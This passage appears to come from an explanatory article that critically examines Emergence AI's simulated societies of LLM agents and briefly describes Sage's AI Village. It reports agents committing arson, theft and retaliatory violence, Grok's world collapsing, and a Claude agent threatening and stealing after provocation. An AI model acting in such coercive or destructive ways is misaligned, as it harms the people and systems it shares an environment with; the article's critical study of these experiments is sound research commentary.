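The peaceful behaviour also followed the agents' instructions. Flora, the resource strategist, was told to design taxes and make doing nothing expensive. In the Claude world, Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents, and the others passed it on the first day.

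All five worlds used the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain why the worlds differed. The models responded differently to the same invitations, but the experiment can't show how each model would behave without them. A Grok society whose mediator had instructions to calm people down might have lasted much longer, and one with unlimited energy could not have starved. Akkil and colleagues also chose cheaper versions of the models, including a version of Grok that doesn't reason before it acts, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking of the companies' best models.

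### Whether the worlds converged

Akkil and colleagues write that the five worlds "converge to distinct attractor states". They ran each condition several times, without saying how many, and report one representative run of each. They say the numbers varied between runs but the general pattern in each world stayed the same. If so, the differences between worlds are probably not just chance. A reader still can't tell whether the mixed world, for example, usually keeps three agents or sometimes keeps eight.

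Similar results from the same starting point also do not establish an attractor. That would require starting the societies differently, or disturbing them, and checking whether they end up in the same condition. The platform's operators can introduce a rogue agent or a sudden shortage, but the reported runs include no such test. Extinction is the exception, because a society with no surviving agents cannot change further. The Gemini world is the hardest to describe as having converged, because its agents were committing crimes faster at the end than at the beginning, even though its population was stable.

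The researchers assigned the labels for the five states by hand, using written definitions. They define "collapse" as losing more than half of the agents before the end of the run. Three worlds meet that definition, but only Grok's received the label. They classified GPT-5-mini's world as "dysfunction without governance", which by definition requires an intact population, and the mixed world as "complexity". They also claim that the outcomes cluster around a few types instead of spreading along a continuum, but they gave each of the five worlds a different label, so no type has more than one example.

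Another claim is that the first week was enough to see where each world was heading. This is true of the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds, because their agents were dead by then. It is less convincing for the mixed world, where the crime count levelled off only around the eleventh day, by which time seven agents had died, according to Emergence AI. A proper test would be to predict the final outcome of new runs from their first few days.

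Emergence AI says that societies of AI agents either coordinate fully or collapse into total dysfunction, with little in between. Its own Gemini world is a clear counterexample, since it had frequent arson but also a full population and a working town hall.

The mixed world provides some evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours, as in the debates between different models. Grok's agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% when they lived with other models. This may be because the fights in the Grok world were chains of retaliation, which need several willing participants.

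The better-known example is weaker evidence. Emergence AI says that Claude agents, peaceful on their own, adopted coercive tactics when mixed with other models' agents. The two Claude agents in the mixed world committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade, on one day. After another agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations. Kade's response shows that severe provocation could get a Claude agent to retaliate, but not that Claude agents gradually absorbed their neighbours' norms.

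### A village with changing goals

The AI Village, a project of the non-profit organisation Sage, puts models from several companies in a shared chat and gives each its own computer. It runs for only a few hours a day. At three hours a day, it would take four months to run for as many hours as Emergence World did in 15 days. If the agents keep their records and expect to resume the next day, a nightly break is a longer gap between two stages rather than an end to the interaction.

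The changing goals matter more, because they mean no single score covers the village's whole run. The organisers first asked the agents to raise money for charity and later gave them other projects. Each project can have a clear result, such as the amount raised by a certain date, but the standard of success changes with every new goal. An agent that was good at raising money may be poor at the next task, so its overall rank would depend on which goals the organisers chose.
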